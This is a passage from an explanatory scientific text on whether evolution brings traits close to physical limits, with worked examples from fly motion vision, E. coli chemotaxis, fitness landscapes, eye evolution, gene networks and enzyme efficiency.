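It is possible to detect a movement much smaller than a pixel because a small shift in a blurred pattern slightly changes the light at many receptors. Microscopists use the same principle to track single molecules more finely than the diffraction blur. The limit on precision then comes from photon shot noise, and Bialek estimates it as follows:

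1. Let C be the contrast of the pattern (the typical fractional variation in its brightness) and φ₀ the angle over which the lens blurs it. A shift of δθ changes the light at one receptor by a fraction of about C × δθ/φ₀.
2. A receptor that registers R photons per second for a time τ measures brightness with a relative error of 1/√(Rτ).
3. Dividing the change by the error and squaring the result gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of one receptor.
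4. The noise in each receptor is independent, so the ratios of N receptors add up:

SNR ≈ N × (δθ/φ₀)² × C² × R × τ

In the experiments, R was about 10,000 photons per second, C was about 0.1 and τ was 10 to 20 milliseconds, so C²Rτ was about 1. H1 combines signals from about 1,000 receptors. The SNR therefore reaches 1 when the shift is φ₀/√1000, which is about a thirtieth of the blur, or about 0.04 degrees.

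The observed 0.12 degrees is three times the estimated limit. Part of the difference comes from how success is defined. If the noise follows a bell curve, choosing correctly 75% of the time requires an SNR of about 1.8, which raises the limit to about 0.05 degrees. The inputs are all round numbers, so the estimate could easily be wrong by more than that.

A more careful calculation used the measured noise of the fly's photoreceptors and tracked how the signal grew after each jump. H1's performance was within a factor of two of the optimum for about the first 30 milliseconds. The researchers also reconstructed a continuously changing velocity from H1's spikes, and the neuron was again within a factor of two of the limit over a range of frequencies.

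This calculation sets a less demanding limit than the estimate from photons alone because it includes the photoreceptors' own noise, which exceeds that of an ideal photon counter when the light changes quickly. It therefore compares the fly with a constrained optimum, the best performance possible with the noisy receptors it has, and measures how much the fly loses between its receptors and H1.

### Why the best estimate can be biased

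Experiments since the 1950s have suggested that insects detect motion by correlating the signals of neighbouring receptors. If the contrast of a scene doubles, a correlator's estimate of the speed quadruples, even though the true speed is the same. Dividing the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space would give the right speed at any contrast.

However, division is very sensitive to noise. In a nearly uniform part of the scene, the spatial change is close to zero, so a small error in it can produce a large error in the speed. Bialek and Marc Potters calculated the estimate with the smallest average squared error. It resembles division when the signals are clear and a correlator when they are noisy, because the correlator's bias then causes less error than noise does in division.

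Which method is better outdoors depends on what natural scenes look like. To find out, de Ruyter van Steveninck's group carried the camera that mimics a fly's eye through the woods and recorded its images and rotation together. For most of these data, the best local estimate was close to a correlator's. A fly that misjudges speed when contrast changes may therefore be estimating motion about as well as possible. Bialek notes that researchers still need to test the detailed predictions against neural responses.

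### The Berg–Purcell limit

*E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs that last about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to reliably compare the concentrations of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time as it swims. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell tends to run for longer before tumbling. Its path is still partly random, but on average it drifts up the gradient, a behaviour known as chemotaxis.

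In 1977, Berg and Purcell, in *Physics of Chemoreception*, asked how accurately such a small cell could measure a concentration. Bialek and Setayeshgar, in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling*, give a short version of the argument:

1. A sensor of width a in a solution of concentration c has about ca³ molecules in its immediate surroundings. A single count of them has a relative error of 1/√(ca³).
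2. Another count adds new information only after diffusion has replaced those molecules. This takes about a²/D, where D is the diffusion constant.
3. In a time τ, the sensor can therefore make about τD/a² independent counts. Averaging them divides the error by the square root of their number:

δc/c ≈ 1/√(ca³ × τD/a²) = 1/√(D a c τ)

A sensor 1 micrometre wide in a 1 µM solution has about 600 molecules around it, so one count has an error of 4%. A small molecule with a diffusion constant of 1,000 square micrometres per second leaves this space in about a millisecond, after which the sensor can make a new independent count. Averaging 17 counts, which takes 17 milliseconds, reduces the error to 1%.

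A cell can approach this limit without being covered in receptors. A molecule that bumps into the surface usually hits it many more times before diffusing away, so it has many chances to find a receptor. Berg and Purcell calculated that 3,100 evenly spread receptors, each with a binding site 1 nanometre in radius, would capture half as many molecules as a completely absorbing cell with a radius of 1 micrometre. The binding sites would cover less than a thousandth of the surface. If the same receptors were packed into a single patch, they would capture only about 2% as many molecules as the absorbing cell.

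### Why bacteria seemed to reach the limit

Berg and Purcell had no direct measurement of the cell's sensing error, so they inferred it from behaviour. They assumed the cell must reliably detect a change in concentration within a single run, because it loses its direction when it tumbles. If the cell compares two successive intervals of length T, the concentration change between them grows in proportion to T, while the random error falls as 1/√T. The ratio of change to error therefore grows as T^1.5, so a gradient a tenth as steep takes 4.6 times as long to detect.

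From published experiments on *E. coli* and the related bacterium *Salmonella*, Berg and Purcell calculated that even a perfect sensor would need about 0.1 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the experiment. Since runs last about a second, real cells seemed to have almost no spare time. Berg and Purcell concluded that the machinery was "nearly optimum". They expected the receptors to be spread widely over the cell surface and nearly every captured molecule to contribute to the signal.

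This became the standard view, and it underlies Bialek's 2024 statement that bacteria must count every arriving molecule. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) still listed bacteria with human night vision and insect eyes as examples of performance near a physical limit. Contrary evidence had been public since 2024, in an earlier version of the *E. coli* study described below. The 2025 paper's own results do not depend on the claim, because it used bacteria only as an introductory example.

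The argument's weak point is its assumption that a cell must measure the gradient reliably in each run. A cell can make mistakes in individual runs and still climb the gradient, because small biases add up. If 51% of its runs went up the gradient, it would make 200 more upward than downward runs in every 10,000. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) expresses Berg and Purcell's condition as a signal-to-noise ratio above 5.3. In the paper's simulations, cells climbed a gradient at a ratio of 0.15.

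The prediction about receptors was also wrong. *E. coli* clusters its receptors densely, which captures fewer molecules than spreading them evenly would.

### Measuring information in single bacteria

To measure how well a cell senses, researchers first have to decide what it needs to know. In a shallow gradient, the useful signal is the relative rate at which the concentration is changing as the cell swims:

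s = d(log c)/dt

A rise of 1% per second is the same signal at high and low concentrations. Information about the absolute concentration, or about how it was changing ten seconds ago, does little to help a cell that must tumble or keep going now. Mattingly and colleagues therefore counted only information about the current value of s. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

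They first calculated how much of this information a perfect sensor could extract from the arriving molecules. For weak signals, the maximum rate in bits per second is about

I_max ≈ γ / (4 × τ_v × ln 2), with γ = 2 × r × g² × σ² × τ_v³

Here r is the number of molecules that arrive per second, g is the steepness of the gradient, σ is the typical swimming speed along it, and τ_v is roughly how long the cell keeps its direction. In 1 µM aspartate, an attractant to which *E. coli* is especially sensitive, r was about 120,000 per second, σ was 12 micrometres per second and τ_v was 1.2 seconds. If the concentration rises by 5% per millimetre, γ is about 0.15 and a perfect sensor could obtain about 0.045 bits per second.

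The real cell's receptors control an enzyme called CheA, whose activity determines how often the cell tumbles. The team attached fluorescent labels to two proteins that CheA influences. The labels exchange energy when the proteins are close together, and the resulting change in colour reveals CheA's activity inside a single cell. The researchers then made three sets of measurements:

- They tracked swimming cells to find σ and τ_v.
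- They fixed cells in a tiny channel, repeatedly raised and lowered the aspartate concentration by small steps, and recorded how strongly CheA responded.
- They kept the concentration constant and recorded how much CheA's activity fluctuated anyway.

The fluctuations were much larger than irregular arrivals of aspartate could cause. In very shallow gradients, CheA's activity carried at best about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules provided, or about 0.0006 bits per second in the example above. This share peaked at an aspartate concentration of about 1 µM. The study, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, appeared in *Nature Physics* in January 2026.

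In a gradient of 40% per millimetre, the share rose to about 10%, even though the cells counted molecules no more accurately. The signal was so strong that even a poor sensor could follow it fairly well, so a perfect sensor would have done better by a smaller margin.

Mattingly and colleagues could not measure everything in the same cell, so they combined measurements from several groups of cells to describe a typical one. They estimated that the best 5% of cells might be about five times closer to the limit, which would still leave them far from it. They also could not detect the fastest fluctuations in CheA, so they assumed that at these speeds the cells respond instantly and have no additional internal noise. If anything, these assumptions make the bacteria look closer to the limit than they are.

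The calculated limit is also modest, because it applies to a receptor cluster with a radius of 60 nanometres. A sphere with a radius of 0.8 micrometres that absorbed every molecule reaching it would receive about 40 times as many as the cluster. *E. coli* would look even less efficient compared with the best possible sensor for a cell of its size.

### From information to climbing speed

Losing 99% of the information does not make the cell 99% slower. Climbing speed depends on how well the cell's estimate of s correlates with the true value. For weak signals, speed is proportional to this correlation, while information is proportional to its square. Speed therefore varies with the square root of information:

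speed of real cell / speed of ideal cell = √(information obtained / information available)

A cell with 1.4% of the information climbs at 12% of the ideal speed, or about eight times slower, and a cell with 10% climbs at 32%, or about three times slower. The team's simulations agreed well with this relation. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the ideal cell's advantage as "few-fold", which fits the steeper gradients better than the shallow ones.

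In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, the same group (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) had earlier reported that *E. coli* performs very well. They derived the highest speed at which a cell could climb a chemical gradient with a given amount of information. One hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of swimming speed. Real cells climbed at 66% of the maximum speed for the information that reached CheA.

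The two results are compatible because they describe different stages. *E. coli* loses most of the available information before or at CheA, then makes good use of what remains. If the 66% also held in the shallow gradients of the later study, the cell's overall speed would be 0.66 × 0.12, or about 8% of the physical maximum. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different attractants and concentrations.

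### How the choice of measure affects the verdict

The units affect these comparisons as they do for photon detectors, so the table expresses each shortfall both ways.

| Comparison | Shortfall in error or speed | Shortfall in signal-to-noise ratio or information |
|---|---|---|
| H1, compared with the rough photon limit | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| *E. coli* in a very shallow gradient, compared with molecule arrivals | 8-fold | 70-fold |
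| *E. coli* in a gradient of 40% per millimetre, compared with molecule arrivals | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| *E. coli*, compared with the best use of the information at CheA | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |

"Within a factor of three" for the fly and "10% of the information" for the bacterium describe almost the same shortfall, though a reader could easily conclude from the wording that the fly was much closer to its limit. Small differences between the two mean little because the tasks differ.

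The result also depends on which noise the comparison takes as given. H1 comes within a factor of two of the optimum given the noise in the fly's photoreceptors. The closest equivalent for *E. coli* is the 2021 comparison, in which the bacterium's speed is also within a factor of two of the best possible given the noise in CheA. The two organisms differ more in their sensors. Bialek describes fly photoreceptors as nearly ideal photon counters over a wide range of light levels, whereas *E. coli* loses most of its information at this first stage.

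Assumptions about averaging time can change the result even more. In 2019, Brumley and colleagues argued that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* senses chemicals to within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Their model assumed that the cell made a new estimate every 0.1 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the signal lasts about 0.45 seconds, so an ideal cell could average for longer. Because the limit depends on the cube of the averaging time, this correction puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit.

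*E. coli* is therefore a clear counterexample to the idea that traits come close to the performance limits set by noise. The fly fits this idea better, although the strongest evidence is about signal processing after the photoreceptors.

### Why *E. coli* might ignore so much information

Endres suggests that bacteria may not need more information. He cites a model of bacterial movement by Brumley and colleagues, in which results varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels. He also cites a proposal by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola that bacteria follow a generalist's strategy, which gives them the highest minimum intake across all the concentration patterns they might meet. This strategy need not be the fastest in any one gradient. Noise may even help by producing occasional very long runs, which carry cells to new patches of food.

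These arguments concern the value of the lost information, and most are compatible with the measured loss. Endres also has a reservation about the method, because the study relies mainly on information theory. He would like to see independent simulations with more biochemical detail and tests in realistic environments.

As with lactase, drift is an unlikely explanation in such a large population, unless faster climbing adds almost nothing to reproduction. Chemotaxis increases fitness where food is unevenly distributed, but returns could diminish well before the physical limit. Laboratory strains may have faced especially weak selection for sensitivity because researchers have long selected them for migrating in groups. These groups create gradients of 100% per millimetre or more as they travel, which are steep enough for a poor sensor to work well enough.

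Mattingly and colleagues consider several other explanations. The cell has to respond over a wide range of concentrations, and its response to a given number of extra molecules weakens at high concentrations while the internal noise stays the same. Receptors for different chemicals share the same clusters, which reduces the response to any one chemical. Clustering probably amplifies the signal enough to overcome noise in the motors that drive swimming, but the tightly linked CheA molecules may add noise. Cells also have to stay near a peak in concentration once they reach it. Finally, a more accurate sensor might use too much energy.

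Measurements on mutants and on more individual cells could narrow these possibilities. If any cell came close to the physical limit, that would show that the available components are good enough. The usual shortfall would then have to come from the resources that better sensing requires or from competing tasks.

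## Whether small evolutionary steps can reach a limit

Even an organism with suitable components may never combine them in the best way, because evolution can only modify what already exists. The fourth condition is that evolution can reach the best design. A series of available mutations must lead to it from the ancestral form, each mutation must be beneficial or nearly neutral when it arises, and the population must be large enough and have enough time to complete the series.

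Biologists picture evolution by small steps as movement across a fitness landscape, a metaphor that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each genotype (a particular genetic sequence) is a location, its fitness is the height of the ground there, and genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours. Selection tends to move a population uphill. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a local peak, so no single mutation improves on it, even if a higher peak exists elsewhere.

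### A blocked path and a way around it

A mutation that is beneficial in one genotype is beneficial in every other if the landscape is smooth, but on a rugged landscape it can become harmful depending on which other mutations are present. In an invented example, two mutations, A and B, together raise fitness by 5%.

| Mutations present | Fitness on a smooth landscape | Fitness on a rugged landscape |
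|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| B only | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| A and B | 1.05 | 1.05 |

If each of these mutations arises once per billion births in a population of a billion bacteria, then on the smooth landscape a copy of A that will eventually take over arises within about 25 generations. It needs roughly 2,000 more generations to spread. B then follows, and the population reaches the peak in about 3,500 generations.

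On the rugged landscape, selection keeps single mutants rare, with about 50 carriers of A and 33 of B at any time. One of these 83 cells produces a double mutant about once in 12 million generations, and each double mutant has about a 10% chance of taking over, so the expected wait for one that does is about 120 million generations. Drift can carry a small population through a less fit intermediate more easily than a large one, but a 2% disadvantage is far too large for drift to overcome even when Ne is 10,000.

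*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) illustrates how a third mutation can open a detour. Suppose that mutation C alone has a fitness of 1.01, C with A has 1.02, and all three mutations together have 1.04. The population can gain C, A and B in turn, then lose C to reach 1.05. Each step increases fitness, and the four steps take about 15,000 generations in total.

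Genes have hundreds or thousands of sites, so they offer many detours that an experiment on a few sites would miss. The genetic code rules out some of these detours, because a single DNA mutation can change a given amino acid into only some of the others.

In a classic 2006 experiment, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues made all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that protects against antibiotics. The five mutations can arise in 120 different orders, but resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them, according to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026). Most direct routes to the highly resistant enzyme were therefore blocked, but evolution could still reach it.

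A population may not take an uphill path even when one exists. Srivastava and colleagues therefore define reachability as the probability that a series of uphill steps ends at a particular genotype. They describe a model in which allowing more variants at each site created more uphill paths to the highest peak but even more paths elsewhere, so the chance of reaching it fell.

### From a light-sensitive patch to a camera eye

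Critics of evolution have often asked how small steps could produce a camera-type eye, which focuses an image through a single lens. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated how many generations this might take.

They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below, and assumed that selection always favours seeing finer spatial detail. The patch first sinks into a pit, whose walls shade each receptor from some directions. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera. Finally, protein becomes concentrated in the transparent material, forming a lens that sharpens the image and lets in more light than a pinhole.

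Nilsson and Pelger divided this sequence into changes of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and counted 1,829 of them. Together they amount to a change by a factor of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million. The proportional change per generation is

R = h² × i × σ

Here h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, i is the strength of selection, and σ is the typical variation in the trait relative to its average. With values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, R is 0.00005, or 0.005% per generation. The number of generations is then

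ln(80 million) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

At one generation per year, the whole process would fit more than 1,000 times into the roughly 540 million years since the early Cambrian, when many animal groups first appear as fossils. Even if evolution were ten times slower, the process would take less than 1% of that time.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's model of eye evolution is theoretical, although people sometimes describe the model as a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger chose the sequence of eye shapes themselves and calculated that vision improved along it, without simulating mutation or competition between animals. The model is therefore good evidence that a smooth path exists through the possible shapes of an eye, but it assumes that suitable heritable variation is always available.

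It also assumes that the light-sensitive cells already exist and leaves out the nerve circuits that use the image. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, which describes a web application for testing the model, reports preliminary support for the estimate but suggests including these circuits. If the circuits evolved more slowly than the optics, they might have delayed each improvement in the optics.

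A lineage that starts from a different design may not be able to reach the same one. A single-lens eye could see far more sharply than an insect's compound eye of the same width. But a single lens forms an upside-down image, whereas the lenses of a typical compound eye together form an upright one, so a gradual conversion would also require rewiring the visual system. Intermediate forms would probably see worse than the compound eye. This may be one reason insects have kept compound eyes despite their poor resolution, although no one has measured the fitness of the intermediates.

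### Peaks that are too many steps away

A population could also fail to reach a peak because the path is too long. On a smooth landscape, a population separated from the peak by n mutations needs only n uphill steps. Kaznatcheev considers other landscapes, where the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of sites, even if there is only one peak.

Three sites are enough to show how a path can wind. Let 0 and 1 stand for the two variants at each site, and suppose that fitness rises in this order:

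000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

Each genotype differs from the next by one mutation, so a population could take seven steps to reach a peak only one mutation from its starting point. With 120 sites, an equally winding path would have about 10³⁶ steps.

In this example, the population could also go directly from 000 to 100. Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. This can happen even when each site's effect depends on only two others. He also showed that, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, no evolutionary process could quickly find a local peak on every landscape of this type, even with sexual reproduction and genetic drift.

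Later work found the same problem in simpler networks of interactions. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) describes a chain of eight-site blocks in which sites interact directly only within a block or between neighbouring blocks. The length of every uphill path from one starting genotype still grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

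Other landscapes with complicated interactions are easy to climb. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) studied landscapes whose sites can be ordered so that the better variant at each site depends only on earlier sites. Until the population reaches the peak, a single uphill step can always correct the first site with the wrong variant, and that site then stays correct. With n sites, a population taking random uphill steps needs at most n steps on average for each such correction, so it reaches the peak in at most about n² steps, or 14,400 for 120 sites. But on some of these landscapes, a population that always took the steepest step could need exponentially many.

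Srivastava and colleagues caution that biologists don't know whether landscapes that force an exponentially long climb exist in nature, and that the models greatly simplify evolution. The theorems describe the worst cases, and typical landscapes could be much easier to climb.

The size of the steps also matters. If a path had 10¹⁸ uphill steps and fitness rose a thousandfold along it, the average advantage per step would be about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, hundreds of millions of times below the threshold at which selection prevails over drift in *E. coli*. The population would then wander along a nearly flat slope instead of climbing steadily. That slope could be close to the peak or far below it, so the length of the path does not show how much performance the population loses by not finishing.

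### A rugged landscape that bacteria can climb

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou and colleagues mapped part of a real fitness landscape. They used gene editing to vary nine neighbouring DNA letters in *E. coli*, which gives 4⁹, or 262,144, possible sequences. These letters encode three amino acids in the active site of dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. According to *Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning*, the researchers grew the bacteria with trimethoprim and calculated fitness from how common each variant was afterwards.

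*How far can you go?* reports that only 17,774 of the variants (6.8%) were viable. The landscape had 514 peaks, most of them with low resistance. Even so, 75% of the uphill paths led to high resistance, according to BioTechniques' *Mapping the fitness landscape of E. coli*. The high peaks could all be reached from nearly the same large set of genotypes. Chance strongly affected which high peak a population climbed, but had much less effect on its final resistance.

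This result suggests that evolution can find a good peak even when there are many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues cite another rugged but navigable landscape, for a bacterial protein that regulates genes. They add that even when a model assigns fitness to genotypes at random, an average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 53% of all genotypes, if each site has four variants and there are many sites. However, many of those genotypes also have paths to other peaks, so populations that could reach a particular peak may often end up on another.

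The experiment covered a tiny part of the possible variation. Dihydrofolate reductase in *E. coli* has 159 amino acids, and a gene of that length has about 10²⁸⁷ possible sequences. A peak found by varying nine nucleotides may not be a peak once the others can change, and a much better enzyme may lie among sequences that small steps can't reach. High resistance to one drug is also a modest achievement compared with reaching a physical limit on reaction speed.

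Neutral mutations can make fitness landscapes easier to cross. Many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, so a population can drift among them without losing fitness until a better shape is one mutation away. In 2022, Sam Greenbury and colleagues found that this redundancy made the fittest shape easier to reach even when they assigned fitness to shapes at random. But populations reach a shape much sooner when many sequences fold into it. In simulations, they sometimes settled on a common shape when a rarer, fitter one was available.

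### Bacteria that are still improving

If populations quickly reached local peaks, fitness in a constant environment should soon stop rising. Richard Lenski's experiment is the longest test of this. Since 1988, researchers have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in a medium with little glucose, moving 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day, or about every 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples so that they can compete the evolved bacteria directly against their ancestor.

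In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed the first 50,000 generations. Average fitness relative to the ancestor after t generations roughly followed the curve

fitness ≈ (1 + 0.005t)^0.096

This gives about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. Late in the experiment, each doubling of elapsed time adds about 7%. The curve has no upper limit, and it fitted the data better than one that levelled off.

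Bacteria can't divide infinitely fast, so physics must eventually stop the increase. The data suggest that these populations had not reached a peak after 50,000 generations in a simple, steady environment. An exponentially long uphill path could produce this pattern, but Wiser and colleagues reproduced the curve with a more ordinary model, in which each beneficial mutation reduces the benefit of later ones and bacteria carrying different beneficial mutations compete.

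One of the twelve populations also made a rare jump. After about 31,000 generations, it evolved the ability to consume the citrate in its medium, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from the population's frozen samples, the ability reappeared mainly in bacteria from later generations, apparently because earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. None of the other eleven populations acquired it for at least 20,000 further generations, although their medium also contained citrate.

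### Soft directions around an optimum

A broad optimum is easier to reach than a narrow one. Bauer and colleagues argue that many biological optima are broad in most directions, so a system can perform almost perfectly even when its parts vary widely.

They write performance F as a function of K parameters θ, such as the positions of receptors or the numbers of different proteins in a cell. At the best setting θ*, the slope is zero in every direction, so close to the optimum the loss depends on the curvature:

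F(θ) ≈ F_max − ½ Σ H_ij (θ_i − θ_i*)(θ_j − θ_j*)

The sum runs over all pairs of parameters. The Hessian matrix H contains the second derivatives of F with their signs reversed. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that affect performance independently of one another, and each eigenvalue λ measures how sharply performance falls when that combination changes. Moving a distance x along an eigenvector lowers performance by ½λx². A combination with a small eigenvalue is called a soft direction.

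Suppose the best performance is 1 and a system has two such combinations, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001. A 1% loss of performance allows the first to move by 0.14 units and the second by 14, if the approximation still holds that far out. The permitted range is proportional to 1/√λ, so an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller allows 100 times as much variation.

Bauer and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for five systems.

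| System | Parameters | Range of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Light receptors in a retina | Positions of the receptors | Many close to zero |
| Fly embryo | Thresholds for reading the levels of two gene products | A factor of ten or more |
| Three-cell model of a crab nerve circuit | 20 numbers of ion channels | About 10 billion |
| Simulated network of 100 neurons | Strengths of output connections | More than 10 billion |
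| Artificial network that classifies images | About 270,000 connection strengths and other settings | A few large values and a long tail with no obvious lower limit |

In the crab circuit, some combinations of channel numbers can therefore vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same change in rhythm. This could explain why real neurons that do the same job often differ greatly in their channels.

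If all the parameters vary at random around the optimum, the average loss for a given overall amount of variation is proportional to K times the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. With 20 eigenvalues spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, this mean is 10⁻⁵, so the average loss is 100,000 times smaller than if every direction were as stiff as the stiffest one.

#### Scattered receptors and regular lenses

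The receptors in a human retina are packed rather irregularly, unlike the regular lattice in an insect's eye. To find out how much this matters, Bauer and colleagues calculated how much information 1,141 receptors would capture from natural scenes. A regular lattice always did best, but Bialek reports that completely random positions were only a few per cent worse over a wide range of conditions, and that random but close packing came even closer to the lattice's performance.

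The same reasoning explains why insect eyes need more regular spacing. In a compound eye, uneven spacing would also make lenses wider or narrower than is best, so it would impair vision much more than it does in a human retina. Evolution has produced a regular pattern only where irregularity would do much harm.

#### What a broad optimum leaves unexplained

The expansion describes the landscape only near an optimum. Soft directions widen the plateau around that optimum, making it a larger target, but a population may still have to cross a deep valley to reach it. Bialek acknowledges that no one really knows the shape of the landscape in real organisms.

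A broad optimum may also mean that the problem was easy, in which case the retina's near-perfect score is weak evidence that selection arranged its receptors well. Highly variable parts are equally weak evidence, because weak selection would produce them even in a system far from its best performance.

The pattern of soft directions depends on the structure of the task as well as on the number of parameters. When Bauer and colleagues gave the images random labels, moderate and large eigenvalues became more common in their artificial network during training, and the pattern did not develop. The network still learned to classify every training image correctly, so the usual soft directions can't be essential for finding an optimum, at least for a training method that adjusts all the connections at once using calculated slopes.

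### A gene network predicted from an optimum

The early fly embryo is a harder problem, because random solutions almost always fail. Its cells must develop differently depending on where they lie between head and tail. Four genes, called gap genes, switch on in overlapping bands along this axis, so the combination of their protein levels indicates a cell's position. These genes respond to three chemical signals from the mother and also regulate one another.

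Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, asked whether they could predict this network without fitting it to fly data. They simulated a row of 70 nuclei, including the random noise in how molecules are made, moved and destroyed. They then adjusted more than 50 parameters to make the protein levels carry as much information about position as possible, while keeping the number of molecules realistic. Identifying every nucleus without error would take log₂(70), or about 6 bits, of information.

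The best network resembling the fly's carried 4.2 bits, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 measured in real embryos. It also reproduced most of the bands and many of the known interactions between the genes. The researchers first biased the main search towards the fly's pattern, then removed the bias to check that they had found a true optimum. Searches that never had this bias also repeatedly found similar networks.

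Among about 1.6 million networks with random parameters, most formed no pattern, and Sokolowski and colleagues estimated the chance of reaching 4 bits to be far below one in a million. Yet many separate searches passed 4 bits and ended at different local optima with similar amounts of information. None of more than 1,000 searches exceeded 5 bits. For this task, a search that gets stuck at a local optimum may lose little information, because many of the optima are nearly as good as the best one found.

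The difficulty of the search also depended on the goal. When the researchers tried to match the fly's average protein levels instead of maximising information, many searches from random starting points got stuck in poor solutions. Maximising information gave a better match to the fly than most of these direct attempts.

Changing the number of genes gave further predictions. Networks with one or two gap genes could not reach 4 bits, even with the same total number of molecules. Networks with three could, but with large errors at some places along the embryo. A fourth gene removed these large errors, and a fifth added little. The fly's having four gap genes therefore looks less like a historical accident.

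The limit of about 4 bits is a constrained optimum. Sokolowski and colleagues used the fly's own maximum rates for making and destroying molecules, and an embryo that developed more slowly or used more energy could carry more information. They also chose which quantity to maximise, although the match with the fly suggests that they chose well.

Numerical optimisation differs from evolution, as the researchers acknowledge. Their method, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse network to escape a local peak, and it can pass through networks that would kill an embryo. The ancestors of flies had to produce living offspring in every generation. The close match suggests that a viable evolutionary route existed anyway, but the calculation doesn't show the steps. Related insects may provide clues. Early experiments indicate that some of them have gap-gene bands in shifted or swapped positions,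 much like some of the alternative optima, but no one has yet established whether these patterns match the predictions in detail.

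## How well the conditions predict enzyme performance

The best-known examples of near-perfect traits, such as photon-counting rods and insect lenses, attracted attention because they perform so well. Conditions based on what these traits have in common will fit them, but might also fit many mediocre traits, and few people study why those traits aren't better.

A fairer test needs many traits that share a physical limit and that nobody chose for their performance. Enzymes come closest, because biochemists have measured thousands of them and no enzyme can work faster than it meets the molecules it acts on. They also show that a list of successes can mislead. The blog Sandwalk (2012) describes a chart by Milo and Last of nearly 2,000 enzymes, in which three popular textbook examples, including triosephosphate isomerase, are among the fastest. Such enzymes complete 10,000 to 100,000 reactions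 per second, whereas the median is about 14.

### Turnover number and catalytic efficiency

Rubisco's speed and its K are examples of two quantities that biochemists measure for enzymes in general. The turnover number, k_cat, is the speed when the substrate (the molecule the enzyme acts on) is plentiful, and the Michaelis constant, K_M, is the concentration that gives half that speed. At substrate concentration S, each enzyme molecule works at the rate

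v = k_cat × S / (K_M + S)

When the substrate concentration S is far below K_M, the reaction rate per enzyme molecule is nearly (k_cat/K_M) × S, where k_cat/K_M is the catalytic efficiency. An enzyme with a k_cat of 10 per second and a K_M of 100 micromolar has an efficiency of 10/0.0001, or 10⁵ per molar per second.

A substrate molecule binds to the enzyme with a rate constant k_f. It then either escapes, at a rate k_r, or becomes product, at a rate k_cat. In this scheme K_M equals (k_r + k_cat)/k_f, so

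k_cat/K_M = k_f × k_cat / (k_cat + k_r)

The fraction on the right is the chance that a bound molecule reacts before it escapes. Since this chance can't exceed 1, the efficiency can't exceed k_f, and k_f depends on how often the molecules meet.

The meeting rate follows from the physics of diffusion:

1. Molecules with diffusion constant D reach a sphere of radius R at a rate of 4πDR times their concentration. For a small molecule (D = 1,000 square micrometres per second) and an enzyme with a radius of 3 nanometres, 4πDR is about 38 cubic micrometres per second.
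2. A one-molar solution contains about 600 million molecules per cubic micrometre, so the rate is about 2 × 10¹⁰ per molar per second.
3. Most arriving molecules touch the wrong part of the enzyme or face the wrong way. Michael Lynch's chapter *Enzymes and Metabolic Pathways* (2022) estimates that this can reduce the rate 100- to 1,000-fold. The loss would be greater if molecules did not often slide or rotate into place after touching.
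4. Crowding inside the cell slows diffusion further, while opposite electric charges can draw the enzyme and substrate together.

Lynch concludes in the chapter that the highest efficiency an enzyme can achieve inside a cell is about 10⁸ to 10⁹ per molar per second. The uncertainty is large enough that an enzyme within a factor of ten of this bound could already be at its limit.

### Triosephosphate isomerase, the "perfect" enzyme

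When cells break down glucose, they split each molecule into two three-carbon compounds, DHAP and GAP. Only GAP can continue along the pathway. Triosephosphate isomerase (TIM) converts DHAP into GAP, and without it cells could gain no net energy from glucose when oxygen is absent.

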